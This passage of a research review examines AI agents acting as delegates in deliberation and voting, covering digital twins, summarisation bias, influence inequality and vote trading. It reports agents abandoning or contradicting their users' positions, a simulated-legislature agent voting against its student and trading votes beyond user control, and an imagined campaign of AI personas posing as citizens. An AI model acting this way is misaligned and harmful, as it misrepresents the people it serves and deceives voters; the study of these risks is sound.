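People also change their minds in discussions, so some of the change in agents' opinions may be faithful. In *DEBATE*, Chuang, Tu and colleagues (2025) measured how much change is normal by recording online discussions among 2,788 Americans in groups of four. They then built a digital twin of each participant from that person's demographics, initial opinion, reasons and first post. Participants rated their private opinions on a six-point scale before and after the discussion. In the groups held back for testing, the spread (standard deviation) of opinions within a group fell by an average of 0.10 among the people and 0.34 among twins running on Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta.

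One participant firmly believed that mainstream news organisations do a bad job, and still believed it at the end. The participant's twin said it had changed its mind and finished at the opposite end of the scale. Chuang and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on other groups' conversations, which reduced the fall in spread to 0.06. The excessive agreement therefore comes at least partly from training, which developers can change. But matching the average amount of movement is easier than moving the right people, and the fine-tuned twins still made errors in predicting individual changes of opinion.

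An agent acting as a delegate should not change its position without asking its user. If an agent may instead change position when it hears a good argument, the platform needs some evidence that the user would have found the argument convincing. Quick agreement among agents does not provide that evidence. When Anthis and colleagues had agents draft policies on groups of cooperating AI systems, all 1,000 discussions ended at the earliest possible round because the agents already agreed. The people those agents represented were also simulated, so the experiment cannot show whether a real group would still have disagreed.

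### Imperfect agents and empty seats

Leaving people out also causes a shared error. If tenants vote less often than homeowners, the result leans towards homeowners, and it leans just as much in a larger city with the same turnout pattern. So agents with correlated errors may still give a more accurate result than leaving people out, as two simulation studies suggest.

*Artificial Delegates Resolve Fairness Issues in Perpetual Voting with Partial Turnout* (Shah, Abels and colleagues, 2025) studies groups that make a long series of decisions. Some voting rules give more weight to people who have often lost before, so that a minority gets its way some of the time. These rules work less well when people miss votes. One of them treats an absent voter as dissatisfied with every decision and keeps increasing her weight, so she returns with more influence than people who voted throughout.

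In each simulation, 20 voters (a majority of 14 and a minority of 6) chose among five options in each of 50 rounds. Every option had scores on five features, such as cost or feasibility. A voter approved an option if its scores, weighted by how much she cared about each feature, passed her threshold, with some random noise in the decision. Her delegate was a small statistical model that estimated her weights and threshold from her past votes and voted on her behalf when she was away.

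When absent voters had no delegates, influence generally became less equal under the rules designed for fairness, and people went longer without a decision they approved of. Delegates largely reversed this unless voters missed more than half of the rounds, which left the delegates too few past votes to learn from.

These delegates had no source of shared bias, because Shah and colleagues trained each one only on its own voter's record. Agents built on language models, by contrast, bring the same background knowledge to every user. The delegates also relied on the assumptions that people weigh features as the simulated voters did and that their preferences never change. The study therefore shows how well delegates can work when the third premise is true. It also suggests a way to make that premise true, by basing an agent's vote on its user's past votes when there are enough of them.

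In *Generative AI voting*, Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras (2024) used language models and data on real voters to rerun three American presidential elections and one participatory budget in the Swiss town of Aarau, where residents voted on how to spend public money. For Aarau, they used both the actual vote and an earlier survey about hypothetical projects. The reruns combined different models, ballot formats, counting rules and descriptions of voters. An early version of the study reported on 81 of these reruns, and the version in the journal *EPJ Data Science* (2026) reports on 363.

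The AI voters matched 84.5% of individual choices in the American elections, which had two options. In Aarau, the AI ballots reproduced 28% of people's preferences between pairs of projects in the survey, which had five projects, and under 6% in the real vote, which had 33. The winning projects were much more similar, with an average match of about 70% under two counting rules designed to give groups of voters a proportional share of the budget.

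The counting rules probably explain much of this apparent cancelling of errors. One of them, the method of equal shares, divides the budget equally among voters and funds a project if its supporters can pay for it together. Cheap projects need few supporters, so they tend to win regardless of who votes. When the researchers removed 80% of the voters without replacing them, 84% of the winning projects still won. Because the outcome depends so little on the ballots, it is weak evidence of the agents' quality.

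A more relevant test looked at people who are likely to abstain. From 252 voters with full data, Majumdar and colleagues removed 126 who had little interest in politics, then gave AI representatives to some or all of them. They measured how much the absences reduced agreement with the full-turnout result, and what share of that loss the representatives restored. If agreement fell from 100% to 80% and representatives raised it to 90%, they would have restored half the loss. Representatives for the uninterested voters restored up to 50% more of the loss than representatives for randomly chosen voters did. On average, representing voters likely to abstain brought back fewer than two wrongly excluded projects and removed one wrongly included project.

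This is encouraging evidence that agents are most useful for groups that would otherwise be under-represented. But all 252 people had voted and completed two surveys, so none was a real abstainer. Someone who neither votes nor answers surveys may hold different views, and would certainly have given an agent less information.

### How large a lean is too large

Suppose a town has equal numbers of homeowners and tenants, and that 70% of homeowners and 30% of tenants support a measure. True support is 50%. But 60% of homeowners vote and only 20% of tenants do, so homeowners cast three times as many votes as tenants. If voters and non-voters within each group have the same mix of views, the result is 60% in favour.

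If every absent person has an agent that reports their vote correctly 75% of the time, with mistakes equally likely for supporters and opponents, the reported support moves towards 50%. Among absent homeowners, where true support is 70%, the agents report 0.7 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 60%. Among absent tenants, where true support is 30%, they report 40%. If the agents also share a bias that adds 15 points to yes, they report 75% and 55%.

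| Who is counted | Homeowners in favour | Tenants in favour | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, in person | 70% | 30% | 50% |
| Only those who turn out | 70% | 30% | 60% |
| Those who turn out, plus agents with balanced mistakes | 66% | 38% | 52% |
| Those who turn out, plus agents with a 15-point lean | 72% | 50% | 61% |

Agents with balanced mistakes remove most of the error caused by low turnout, even though they are wrong a quarter of the time. Agents with the shared lean produce slightly more error than if absent residents were left out. A test of individual accuracy might not distinguish between the two kinds of agent. For example, agents that report supporters correctly 90% of the time and opponents 60% of the time would produce exactly the figures in the last row. Because half the town supports the measure, these agents would also be right 75% of the time in a test on a cross-section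 of residents.

Agents cast 60% of the votes in this town, so each point of lean towards yes moves the result by 0.6 points. Leaving people out is better if the lean exceeds about 13 points. A lean of 8 points, the average gap in the nuclear debate after Jang and colleagues had restated respondents' real answers, would give a result of 57%, which is still better than the 60% from leaving people out. A lean of 31 points, the average gap for the fictional Koreans, would give 71%. Whether using agents is better than leaving people out therefore depends heavily on whether the agents have their users' actual views on the question or have to guess them.

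The town could measure the lean by asking a random sample of absent residents how they would vote and comparing their answers with their agents' votes. With 400 residents and agents that are right three times in four, the estimate would be accurate to within about 5 points, enough to detect a lean of 15. The town could then subtract the lean from the agents' total. But the 400 residents' answers alone would estimate absent residents' support about as accurately, without any agents. For estimating the total, correcting the agents is more precise than polling only if they are right more than three times in four. And because models lean differently on different topics, the town would have to repeat the check for each new kind of question, which would take up some of the attention the agents were supposed to save.

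## What is lost when agents' views are combined

The fourth premise of the argument for agents is that combining views preserves them. Even if every agent reported its user's view perfectly, someone would still have to read the reports. A million opinions of 200 words each come to 200 million words, which would take one person reading 250 words a minute about 13,000 hours, or more than six years of full-time work. A hundred officials could share the reading and finish in under four weeks, but each would have read only one opinion in a hundred and would have to summarise their share for the others. Agents make it less work to write opinions, but reading them takes just as long. Decision-makers will therefore mostly see what the writers of summaries choose to include.

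Beth Simone Noveck, who teaches public servants how to consult the public, calls this compression in *Democracy's Compression Problem* (Reboot Democracy, 2026). She thinks AI is making it affordable for governments to listen, so the harder question is whether they know how to listen well. In her view, no automated summary is neutral, because each one determines what becomes visible and what disappears. She sets five standards for these summaries: fidelity to what people said, plurality, traceability, contestability and a clear link to decisions.

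Suppose 10,000 residents comment on the bus lane that Ana, the shopkeeper, opposes, and a summary reports that traders want the council to drop it. The summary lacks fidelity if most traders only asked for loading bays, and it lacks plurality if it omits the traders who want the lane. Traceability would let a councillor click through to the traders' own comments, and contestability would let Ana challenge that claim before the vote. The last standard would require the council to show what it did with the comments.

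Developers have made most progress on traceability. *Traceable by Design* (2026) describes a system for analysing the 4,325 responses to the European Commission's consultation on its planned Digital Fairness Act, which covers practices such as addictive design and subscriptions that are hard to cancel. VoicesView, the subject of *Public Perceptions of Public Participation in Local Government* (2026), summarises what residents say at council meetings and cites the video of each comment. The videos are a useful safeguard against transcription errors, which speech recognition software makes substantially more often with Black speakers than with white ones. Links to sources help readers check what a summary contains, but they don't help readers find comments that it left out.

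### What AI summaries leave out

Officials who test a summarising model usually check whether it can tell supporters from opponents. *When Models Disagree* (Najera, Moon and colleagues, 2026) found that this check misses large differences in the arguments that models identify. Four models sorted 1,260 public comments on a US rule about which foods shops must stock if they accept food stamps, labelling each comment as for or against the rule and naming its main argument in a word or two. The models' average accuracy at telling support from opposition ranged only from 93% to 96% on 150 comments that the researchers had labelled themselves. The number of different arguments each model found ranged from 137 to 237.

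The lists of arguments also had little in common. On average, two models shared 3% of all the labels that either used, compared with 13% for one model given differently worded instructions. For two lists of 200 labels, 3% means about 12 labels appear on both. Some of the difference is only in wording, since "nutrition" and "healthy food" would count as different arguments. Even so, an agency that checked only the for-or-against labels would have had little reason to prefer one model to another, yet its choice would have affected what it learned about people's reasons.

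Giving the models a fixed list of 17 categories drawn up by nutrition experts removed the deepest disagreements. Najera and colleagues think the list suppressed them without resolving them, because a comment that makes several arguments still has to go into one category. They suggest running several models and having people read the comments on which the models disagree. In a trial with 40 comments, a human reader who reconsidered after seeing the models' labels often came up with a description that none of the models had offered.

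Unusual views are at particular risk of being lost. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) reports a test of 18 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. For each of two questions, one about tariffs and one about how AI changes people's lives, 1,000 Americans wrote an opinion and said whether they thought it differed from most people's. The models summarised the opinions, and a separate model, trained on human ratings, scored how well each summary represented each person. Every model's summaries scored lower for people who thought they were in the minority. On a scale from 0 to 1, the gap was as large as 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI, which is about 0.6 and 0.2 of a point on the five-point scale the human raters used.

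The researchers also used software to pick out the opinions least like the others, and found average gaps of 0.03 and 0.04. Randomly chosen groups of the same size had gaps of only 0.001 to 0.002, so the minority's small size does not explain the result. The people the software picked out were mostly not those who felt their opinions were unusual. The latter had often written something tentative, such as that they needed more data before judging tariffs. The software picked out odd arguments, such as that tariffs restart conversations about race. Summaries therefore seem to lose both hesitation and eccentricity. On Habermolt, hesitation may disappear before the summary is written, because the platform's instructions forbid agents to hedge.

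A rare view can score lower without being treated unfairly, because a short summary that gives every view its proportional share of space will describe a rare view in less detail than a common one. The study does not separate this effect from giving rare views less than their share. The scoring model's scores also correlated only moderately with human ratings (about 0.48), although the general-purpose models that the researchers tried as judges did worse.

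Summaries improved as the number of opinions rose from 10 to about 100, but not beyond that. A platform with a million participants would probably have to summarise in stages, and *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (Cunningham, Cross and Greene, 2025) gives some reason to think that this can help. In the study, five models summarised debates in the European Parliament. When given a whole debate at once, the models tended to leave out people who spoke in the middle, and instructions to give all speakers equal attention made no difference. It helped to have the models summarise each speech separately, under headings such as position, argument and proposal, and then combine the results.

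Working in stages did not remove the other biases. Summaries still represented speakers of languages other than English less faithfully. They also still represented left-of-centre parties more faithfully than others, mainly because the models omitted more of what the other parties said. Cunningham and colleagues warn that standard automatic measures can give a high score to a summary that turns an opponent of a proposal into a supporter, because most of the content still matches.

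Models may also favour the groups whose arguments they produce most readily. *DOCKET* (2026) links 42.3 million comments on proposed US regulations to the agencies' responses. When asked how a proposed rule should change, models mostly repeated points that government bodies and industry had made. They rarely raised the points of labour unions, advocates or individuals, even when given a persona. The test covered writing comments, not summarising them, but agents that draft joint statements do both. Such omissions could affect the final rules, because agencies that rewrote a provision adopted commenters' wording 11% to 26% of the time.

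### One statement for everyone

Low and colleagues wanted Habermolt's joint statements to be representative, so that agents would recognise their users' views in them, and actionable, so that a policymaker could draft from them. Using the opinions from ten deliberations, they compared the deployed method, in which agents rank statements they have written themselves, with nine others.

To score representativeness, an AI judge read an agent's opinion and its notes about its user, then chose between the method's statement and a baseline statement that a language model had written in a single call from all the opinions. The judge made each choice twice, with the order of the statements reversed, and the researchers counted only consistent verdicts. The score is the share of these verdicts that the method won, so the baseline scores 0.5 by definition. For actionability, the judge rated each statement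 from 1 to 5. "AI systems should be transparent and accountable" gets a 2 because it doesn't specify who must do what. A rule that AI providers must publish documentation within 30 days of releasing a model, with a yearly independent audit, gets a 4.

The researchers repeated all the scoring with a second judge. The table gives the results for four of the ten methods.

| Method | Representativeness, GPT-5.4 mini | Representativeness, Claude Haiku 4.5 | Actionability, GPT-5.4 mini | Actionability, Claude Haiku 4.5 |
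|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single call (baseline) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Single call, asked to be specific | 0.26 | 0.87 | 3.9 | 2.9 |
| Habermolt's deployed ranking | 0.62 | 0.93 | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| The same rankings, counted differently | 0.57 | 0.88 | 2.3 | 1.6 |

Low and colleagues conclude that representativeness trades off against actionability. Both judges rated the deployed method as the most representative and the specific statement as the most actionable, but they disagreed about how much representativeness the specific statement gave up. GPT-5.4 mini preferred it to the baseline in 26% of the verdicts that counted, and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 87%. If GPT-5.4 mini is right, the specific statement suits few participants. If Claude Haiku 4.5 is right, a designer could roughly double actionability, from 1.5 to 2.9, while losing only 0.06 in representativeness.

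The experiment shows little about how steep the trade-off is, because it covered only ten deliberations and the two judges' scores were so far apart. Low and colleagues average the judges in their main chart, which gives the specific statement a score of 0.57 and hides the disagreement. The two judges' scores may also cover different sets of agents, because inconsistent verdicts were excluded separately for each judge. The researchers could settle the matter by showing users both statements and asking which they would sign.

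The five methods that separated writing statements from choosing them did worse than the baseline under both judges, with representativeness scores between 0.11 and 0.42. Low and colleagues had expected separation to help, because they thought agents would write worse statements if they were also competing to win the vote. Changing how the platform counted the rankings made little difference.

Vagueness is harder to remove. Habermolt instructs agents to rank vague statements low, but the winners still averaged only 2.2 and 1.5 for actionability. Low and colleagues suggest having a model rewrite the winning statement to make it more specific. But no agent would have ranked the new text, and people tend to disagree about the details. Every trader's agent might endorse "better buses and a thriving high street", but if the rewrite adds that only buses may use the street from seven to ten in the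 morning, Ana's support will depend on when her deliveries come.

Vague wording may also explain why agents agreed at the first opportunity in all 1,000 of the policy discussions that Anthis and colleagues ran. One idea was to require human approval for high-stakes actions. People can accept that rule whether they think nearly every action is high-stakes or hardly any are. The researchers later used budgets, whose percentages can be read in only one way, and the outcomes varied more.

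*The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) raises a similar doubt about the Habermas Machine. Participants in those experiments ranked and criticised statements but did not talk to one another, so high rankings cannot show whether they reasoned their way to common ground or the model found wording that everybody could accept. The machine's developers concede a different weakness in *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* The fairness of the vote depends on how well a model predicts each person's ranking, and no model will predict perfectly. They suggest letting participants see and correct the predictions during the discussion, but an absent user represented by an agent could not do this.

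### Do agents' statements cover more views?

A joint statement written by agents might still be better than what organisations publish now. Gudiño-Rosero tested this with Swiss political parties, whose press releases present one position on behalf of many lawmakers. He built agents for 138 lawmakers in six parties from their votes, speeches and other documents between 2003 and 2023. Each party's agents then set out their positions on twelve proposals that went to popular votes between 2024 and 2026, always in line with how the real lawmakers had voted. For each proposal, an AI mediator drafted four short statements for the party. The agents rated and criticised the drafts, and the mediator used the criticism of the top-rated one to write four more. This ran for five rounds.

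To measure coverage, Gudiño-Rosero divided the lawmakers into factions by their past votes. A statement covers a faction if the faction's agents give it an average rating of at least 3.75 out of 5 for representing their views. A statement that covers two of four factions scores 0.5, whatever the size of the factions. The table counts the proposals on which the agents' statement clearly covered more factions than the party's press release. In the last column, the ratings are based on the lawmakers' own speeches about the same proposals instead of the agents' records.

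| Party | Rated from agents' records | Rated from speeches |
|---|---|---|
| Social Democrats | 10 of 12 | 7 of 9 |
| Greens | 9 of 12 | 7 of 8 |
| The Centre | 9 of 10 | 6 of 7 |
| FDP.The Liberals | 9 of 10 | 3 of 7 |
| Swiss People's Party | 7 of 11 | 5 of 8 |
| Evangelical People's Party | 3 of 7 | 1 of 3 |

Overall, the agents' statements did better than the press releases in 47 of 62 cases. This comparison favored the agents' statements because the agents that judged the final versions had also guided the revisions, while the press releases had no such help. Ratings based on speeches are a fairer test, and the agents' statements still did better in 29 of 42 cases there, although the Liberals' advantage disappeared. A language model produced all the scores in both tests, and no lawmakers rated the texts.

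The agents were also less reliable for conservative parties. Gudiño-Rosero had both the agents and the speech-based method rate the press releases. The correlation between their ratings was 0.68 for the Social Democrats, but only 0.22 for the Swiss People's Party and 0.25 for the Centre. This makes the Centre's nine wins out of ten less certain. He suggests that conservatives' positions may be more varied, or that left-wing speakers more often state outright what they want done, which makes their views easier to extract.

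Press releases have other purposes too, such as persuading voters and showing a united party. A statement can also reflect a faction's views without revealing that the faction exists. The Centre opposed an initiative to create a national climate fund, and in its press release it objected to the cost and pointed to what the government already spends. The agents' version also opposed the fund but granted that climate protection and social justice were important goals. A Centre lawmaker with some sympathy for the fund could see her concerns in that sentence, but a voter could not tell from it whether anyone in the party had disagreed. Gudiño-Rosero acknowledges this and proposes that future statements list the points on which a party's representatives differ.

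### Several statements in proportion

An alternative is to publish a few statements that contradict one another. In generative social choice, a language model writes the options and predicts how much each person would agree with them. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) uses this method to turn many opinions into a short set of statements, each expressing one whole viewpoint. With 100 people and five statements, each statement represents 20 people. The procedure looks for a statement that a group of 20 people would all rate as highly as possible, assigns it to them, and repeats the process with the other 80.

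The guarantee covers only groups large enough to deserve a statement of their own, here at least 20 people, so a view held by only 15 has no guaranteed place. If 20 people would all rate some possible statement at least 5 out of 6, the procedure must give at least one of them a statement they rate 5 or higher. This applies to any statement that could be written, including those no participant thought of. As with the guarantee for simulated populations, the other 19 may get statements they rate lower.

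Fish and colleagues tried the method on abortion policy, where a single consensus text would probably say very little. They collected opinions from 100 Americans, produced five statements, and matched each to one of five equal-sized groups in a new sample of 100. Of these, 84 said their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one felt less than well represented. This is better evidence than most of the studies above offer, because the people being represented gave the ratings. The study shows that five statements can describe a divided public, but not that the five groups could agree on a law.

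A fixed number of statements still excludes small groups. The follow-up paper, *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025), limits the total number of words instead. In its example, nine people hold one opinion and one person holds the opposite. Two statements of equal length would represent everybody but mislead the reader about how common each view is. Under the paper's rule, the majority's view gets nine-tenths of the space.

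The researchers tested the method on suggestions for improving the city of Bowling Green, Kentucky. With 41 residents and 164 words, each resident controls four words, so two people who both want a late bus to the hospital can combine their shares to get an eight-word statement. Residents' estimated satisfaction with the statements assigned to them averaged 3.54 on a scale from 1 to 6, compared with 3.06 when the researchers just asked the model for a proportional summary and 2.79 when they grouped similar opinions and gave each group a statement. The researchers also checked whether any large enough group would have been better off with one of 100 other statements. This was true of 5% of those statements for their method and 13% for the summary request.

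The estimates came from GPT-4o, which had also written the statements. Boehmer and colleagues tried to avoid having it evaluate its own statements by scoring with a different set of instructions, and they report that the two sets of scores were fairly weakly correlated. This makes the test more independent, but it also means that at least one set poorly predicted what residents wanted. The formal guarantee weakens gradually as predictions get worse, so a group has to be larger, and prefer another statement more strongly, before it can be sure of better treatment.

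Large groups are a further obstacle. The procedure took between 31 and 65 minutes for groups of 41 to 80 people, and the model wrote worse statements when it had to satisfy many people with diverse opinions. Fish and colleagues prove that a random sample of participants can be enough to keep their guarantee with high probability, if people's preferences follow some pattern. In that case, a large city could build its set of statements from a sample.

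### Reporting the disagreement

A map of opinion, like the ones Polis produces, keeps people's statements in their own words but recommends nothing. Officials who receive a map or a set of statements still have to choose, and some residents will lose. But the losing view appears in the record, so its supporters can ask officials why they rejected it.

A record of the arguments would give them more information. *KITA AI* (Mayoral-Macau, Lai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that reports a failure to agree as a result. A language model proposes the groups that a policy affects and creates a persona for each, with its own demographic identity and values. The personas then make proposals and object to one another's, and each objection must quote the argument it attacks. The software stores the exchange as a network of arguments and counterarguments. A proposal counts as agreed only if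 it survives the objections. If none does, the system reports the competing positions and assesses each one by several standards, such as the United Nations' development goals.

For Ana's bus lane, such a report might show that traders and passengers agree about loading bays but not about the hours, and that nobody has answered the traders' point about morning deliveries. A council could act on that more easily than on a sentence about thriving high streets. But the rules of debate can also lose views. In this system, an objection that receives no reply counts as conceded. A personal agent that did not know how its user would reply could therefore concede a point she would have defended.

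Mayoral-Macau and colleagues warn that the results carry the biases of the underlying models and that nobody should treat them as a consultation with the population. They also note that no later step can recover a voice missing from the original list. In this report's terms, the personas are a simulated public. If the arguments came from people's own agents, a council would not have to rely on a model's estimate of who is affected, but the network would still contain nothing from residents without one.

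## Who gains influence when agents speak for people

The argument for agents assumes, as its fifth premise, that people keep equal influence regardless of which model each person's agent runs on or how she instructs it. In an election, a forceful campaigner's ballot counts for no more than anyone else's. But when agents write a policy together, one agent may shape it more than another, even if both report their users' views perfectly.

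### How an agent's manner affects the result

Anthis and colleagues tested this with a process designed to give everyone an equal hearing. Each agent first interviews its user, with an opening question and two follow-ups. Five agents then discuss the policy under aliases. Each sends one message per round, a limit the researchers set because speaking time in human groups is often very uneven across status and gender. After every round, another model, the Policy Writer, drafts or revises the policy to reflect the agents' messages.

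The researchers ran 5,947 discussions in which agents for simulated people divided a budget among four priorities. Each agent received random instructions about its manner, such as how long its messages should be. The researchers measured influence as the similarity between the budget a person wanted and the group's final budget. Suppose a group is dividing a budget for tackling deepfakes, and Nadia wants 60% spent on detection, 20% on teaching people to spot them, and 10% each on penalties and on removing fakes from websites. If the group settles on 40, 30, 15 and 15, the similarity is 80. If her agent argues more effectively and the group settles on 46, 27, 13 and 14, the similarity is 86. The extra 6 points mean 6% of the money has moved to where she wanted it.

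That is about as much as an average agent achieves just by taking part. In a second set of 6,000 discussions, where every agent ran on one of Google's Gemini models, the final budgets averaged 75.0 in similarity to what each represented person wanted. Budgets from groups in which the person had no agent averaged 68.8, so having an agent added 6.2 points. The table shows how much difference the agent's manner made in these discussions.

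| Change in the agent | Points gained |
|---|---|
| Messages of 100 words instead of 5 | 3.4 |
| Least cooperative instead of most cooperative | 3.1 |
| Asking for the user's own percentages instead of giving no numbers | 2.5 |
| Asking for exaggerated percentages instead of giving no numbers | 2.1 |
| Speaking last in each round instead of first | 1.8 |
| Most influential Gemini model instead of least influential | 1.3 |
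| Step-by-step logic instead of emotional appeals | No detectable effect |

The figures for length and cooperativeness extend the average effect of each step to the full range the researchers tested. If the effects can be added together, an agent that writes long, stubborn messages, asks for exact percentages and speaks last would gain its user about 11 points. An agent with the opposite settings would gain 0.4 points, barely more than not taking part.

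The same pattern appeared in the main experiment, which used models from five companies. Claude Opus 5 had the most influence and Mistral Large had the least. Agents that exaggerated their demands gained significantly less than honest ones, perhaps because they were told to wait for the first draft before inflating their numbers.

Gemini 3.6 Flash wrote all the budgets, so the advantage of writing long messages and speaking last may come partly from how that model reads a transcript. A different Policy Writer might respond differently.

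Some inequality may be justified. Anthis and colleagues note that people with more detailed and assertive views could reasonably want agents that write more and concede less. If a bus lane would close Ana's shop, she has more to say about it than someone who never uses the street. But a user who hardly cares can give an agent the same instructions. In the human study, participants with less cooperative agents were keener on being represented, so many users would probably choose such agents. If everybody did, the advantage would disappear and discussions would be longer, with less compromise.

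### Votes for sale in a student legislature

A yes-or-no vote gives everyone equal weight but doesn't show how much anyone cares. Legislators get around this by trading votes, and *Training AI to Govern for Us* describes an attempt to have agents do the same. A week after the Stanford students trained agents to vote for them, their instructors put all thirty agents into a simulated legislature, which voted on the three shareholder proposals that had divided the class most. Each agent had 100 tokens and could make public statements or pay other agents to change their votes. The software enforced every deal. Students could read their own agent's reasoning but could not overrule it.

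One agent sold its vote on the proposal its student cared about least, then spent the tokens on the other two. The student thought this was just what he would have wanted, though the instructors say it may have been a fluke. Another agent switched sides on the proposal that mattered most to its student, for no clear reason. A third voted against its student's preferences on all three proposals and persuaded nobody to make a deal. Many agents paid others that were already voting the way they wanted. Paying a supporter can make sense if an opponent might offer more, but the instructors saw no obvious sign that the agents had considered this.

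The agent that got all three votes wrong may have done so by chance rather than because of bargaining. In the earlier voting test, agents matched only 62% of their students' votes. If they were equally accurate here and made their mistakes independently, we would expect one or two of the thirty to get all three votes wrong.

The student whose agent switched sides suspected that she had told it what she believed but not how strongly. The instructors concluded that an agent needs to know what its user would fight for, what she would trade for something more important, and what she would never concede. Suppose Ana cares ten times as much about loading bays as about library hours, and Ben cares ten times as much about library hours as about loading bays. If each agent gives way on its user's minor issue in return for support on the major one, both gain. An agent that knows only how Ana would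 vote on each issue might just as easily trade away the loading bays.

This was a single run, and the instructors want at least twenty more with different rules. They also point out that the tokens were worth nothing outside the game, so the agents had little reason to bargain well. Every student started with the same number of tokens, but if the stakes were real and users could buy more, the agents of the rich could outbid everyone else's.

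Complicated rules could also favour the most capable agents. In an earlier experiment by the same instructor, agents wrote their own constitution, which grew from under 200 words to almost 10,000 in twelve sessions. The agents mostly debated procedure and raised concerns that they had created loopholes they could no longer track.

### What people choose to tell their agents

Users can also affect the result by deciding how much their agents know. Chen, Huang and Luo (2025), in *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, model two people, Alice and Bob, whose agents choose a weekend activity for them. Each agent starts from a default, the model's idea of what people in general like, and moves towards its user's view as the user reveals more:

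reported position = λ × true position + (1 − λ) × default

Here λ runs from 0 for a user who reveals nothing to 1 for a user who reveals everything. The group's choice is the average of the two reported positions. Each person wants that choice to be close to her own position, but revealing more takes time and reduces her privacy. Chen and colleagues assume that revealing everything would be infinitely burdensome, so in their model nobody does it.

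Suppose a scale runs from 0, a loud party, to 100, a quiet evening at home, and the default is 50. The table applies the cost formula from Chen and colleagues' simulations to three cases. Ten points on this scale count as one unit in their model.

| Alice wants | Bob wants | Alice's agent reports | Bob's agent reports | Choice made by agents | Choice made in person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 20 | 77 | 23 | 50 | 50 |
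| 80 | 80 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 80 |
| 80 | 60 | 74 | 50 | 62 | 70 |

When Alice and Bob disagree, each reveals a lot to stop the other from pulling the choice away from what they want, and the agents choose what the two would have chosen in person. When they want the same thing, each leaves some of the explaining to the other, and they end up with something neither wanted. In the last case, Bob tells his agent nothing, and the choice is 2 points from what he wants instead of 10, but 18 points from what Alice wants instead of 10. Chen and colleagues prove that the two people's combined loss, based on the squares of these distances, is never smaller than if they had taken part themselves, though one of them can still gain, as Bob does.

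In a larger group, each person's report has less effect on the average, so each person has less reason to spend time explaining their views to their agent. A thousand users who sensibly reasoned this way might tell their agents almost nothing. The result would then be close to the model's default, which would be another source of correlated error.

The model covers only what people withhold, but averaging also rewards lying. Suppose Alice wants 80, Bob wants 30, and their agents repeat exactly what they hear. Honest reports give an average of 55. If Alice tells her agent that she wants 100, the average rises to 65, which is closer to what she wants. If Bob responds by claiming to want 0, it falls to 50. The result is only 5 points from the honest average, but both agents now have a false record of what their users want. On Habermolt, where an agent uses the same memory in every deliberation,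 a lie about one question could distort the agent's opinions on others.

Exaggerating helps a person when every report moves the result and the result falls short of what they want. It doesn't help if the group adopts the middle report. If a third friend wants 50, the middle of 30, 50 and 80 is 50, and it stays at 50 when Alice claims to want 100. Taking the middle report prevents exaggeration from helping when people choose a single number, but not when they rank three or more statements. Every rule for combining rankings that doesn't use chance or let one person dictate the result will sometimes reward a dishonest ranking, and this includes the Schulze method that Habermolt uses.

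### Better agents and more agents

Some people will have better agents than others. Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Inequality*, distinguish inequalities in whether people can use an agent at all, how capable it is, and how many they can run. They point out that, besides access to a language model, a working agent needs software, connections to other systems and some skill to set up.

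Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, found in *Project Deal* (2026) that an agent's capability can matter a great deal in bargaining. Agents bought and sold real belongings for 69 Anthropic employees, each with a budget of $100. The company ran the market four times, and in two of the runs each person had an even chance of getting a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, instead of the much stronger Claude Opus 4.5. People with the stronger model completed about two more deals on average. For the same item, the stronger model got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, in a market where the median price was $12. In one case, it sold a broken bicycle for $65, while the weaker model sold the same bicycle to the same buyer for $38.

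The people with weaker agents didn't seem to notice the disadvantage. On a scale where 4 meant a deal was fair to both sides, participants rated the stronger model's deals at 4.05 and the weaker model's at 4.06. Of the 28 people who had each model as their agent once, 11 preferred what the weaker one had bought and sold for them. In politics the disadvantage would be even harder to see, because policies have no prices to compare.

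Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no significant difference in the market, but less cooperative agents gained influence in Anthis and colleagues' budget discussions. A buyer can walk away from a stubborn seller, but the Policy Writer has to produce a budget, and a stubborn agent may move that budget toward its own position by continuing to object. The market experiment was also much smaller, so it could have missed a modest effect.

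*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) leaves open whether inequality between agents would be worse than existing inequality. Today, a landlord can send a lawyer to a planning meeting that the tenants are too busy to attend. If both sides had agents, the landlord's might be better, but the tenants would at least be represented. Sharp and colleagues likewise expect that widely available agents could reduce inequality by doing work that used to require expensive experts.

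Inequality in the number of agents is more dangerous for voting. If 1,000 residents vote through agents and split 550 to 450, someone could reverse the result by secretly adding 101 agents. Sharp and colleagues warn that wealthy groups could overwhelm officials in a consultation with submissions from many agents. In *The AI Democracy Dilemma* (2026), the political scientist David Altman imagines an extreme case, a referendum in 2029. AI-generated personas posing as mothers, soldiers and factory workers argue for a measure in thousands of online forums, creating an illusion of popular support, and the measure passes with 58% of the vote.

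### When a few systems advise most voters

Even if everyone had one equally good agent, the companies behind those agents could gain influence. Shareholder voting already shows how this can happen. Investment funds that hold shares in thousands of companies can't study every director election and proposal they vote on, so many buy advice from two firms, Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS) and Glass Lewis. Georgetown University's *Proxy Advisors* (2026) reports that observers widely credit the two with more than 90% of the US market. In August 2026 the Justice Department signalled that it might take action against ISS, citing concerns about this concentration, according to Law360's *DOJ Pulls ISS Letter, Signals Possible Antitrust Enforcement*.

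Some large investors are leaving these firms. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Will Curbs on Proxy Advisors Make Shareholder Votes Less Predictable?* (2026) reports that the bank JPMorgan will have its own staff decide how to vote, with help from its own AI tools. In *I Built Myself an AI Delegate* (2026), Andrew Hall, the political scientist who taught the Stanford class, imagines this leading to a future in which three AI systems control 80% of shareholder votes. A company or an activist investor could then focus on influencing three systems instead of persuading millions of shareholders.

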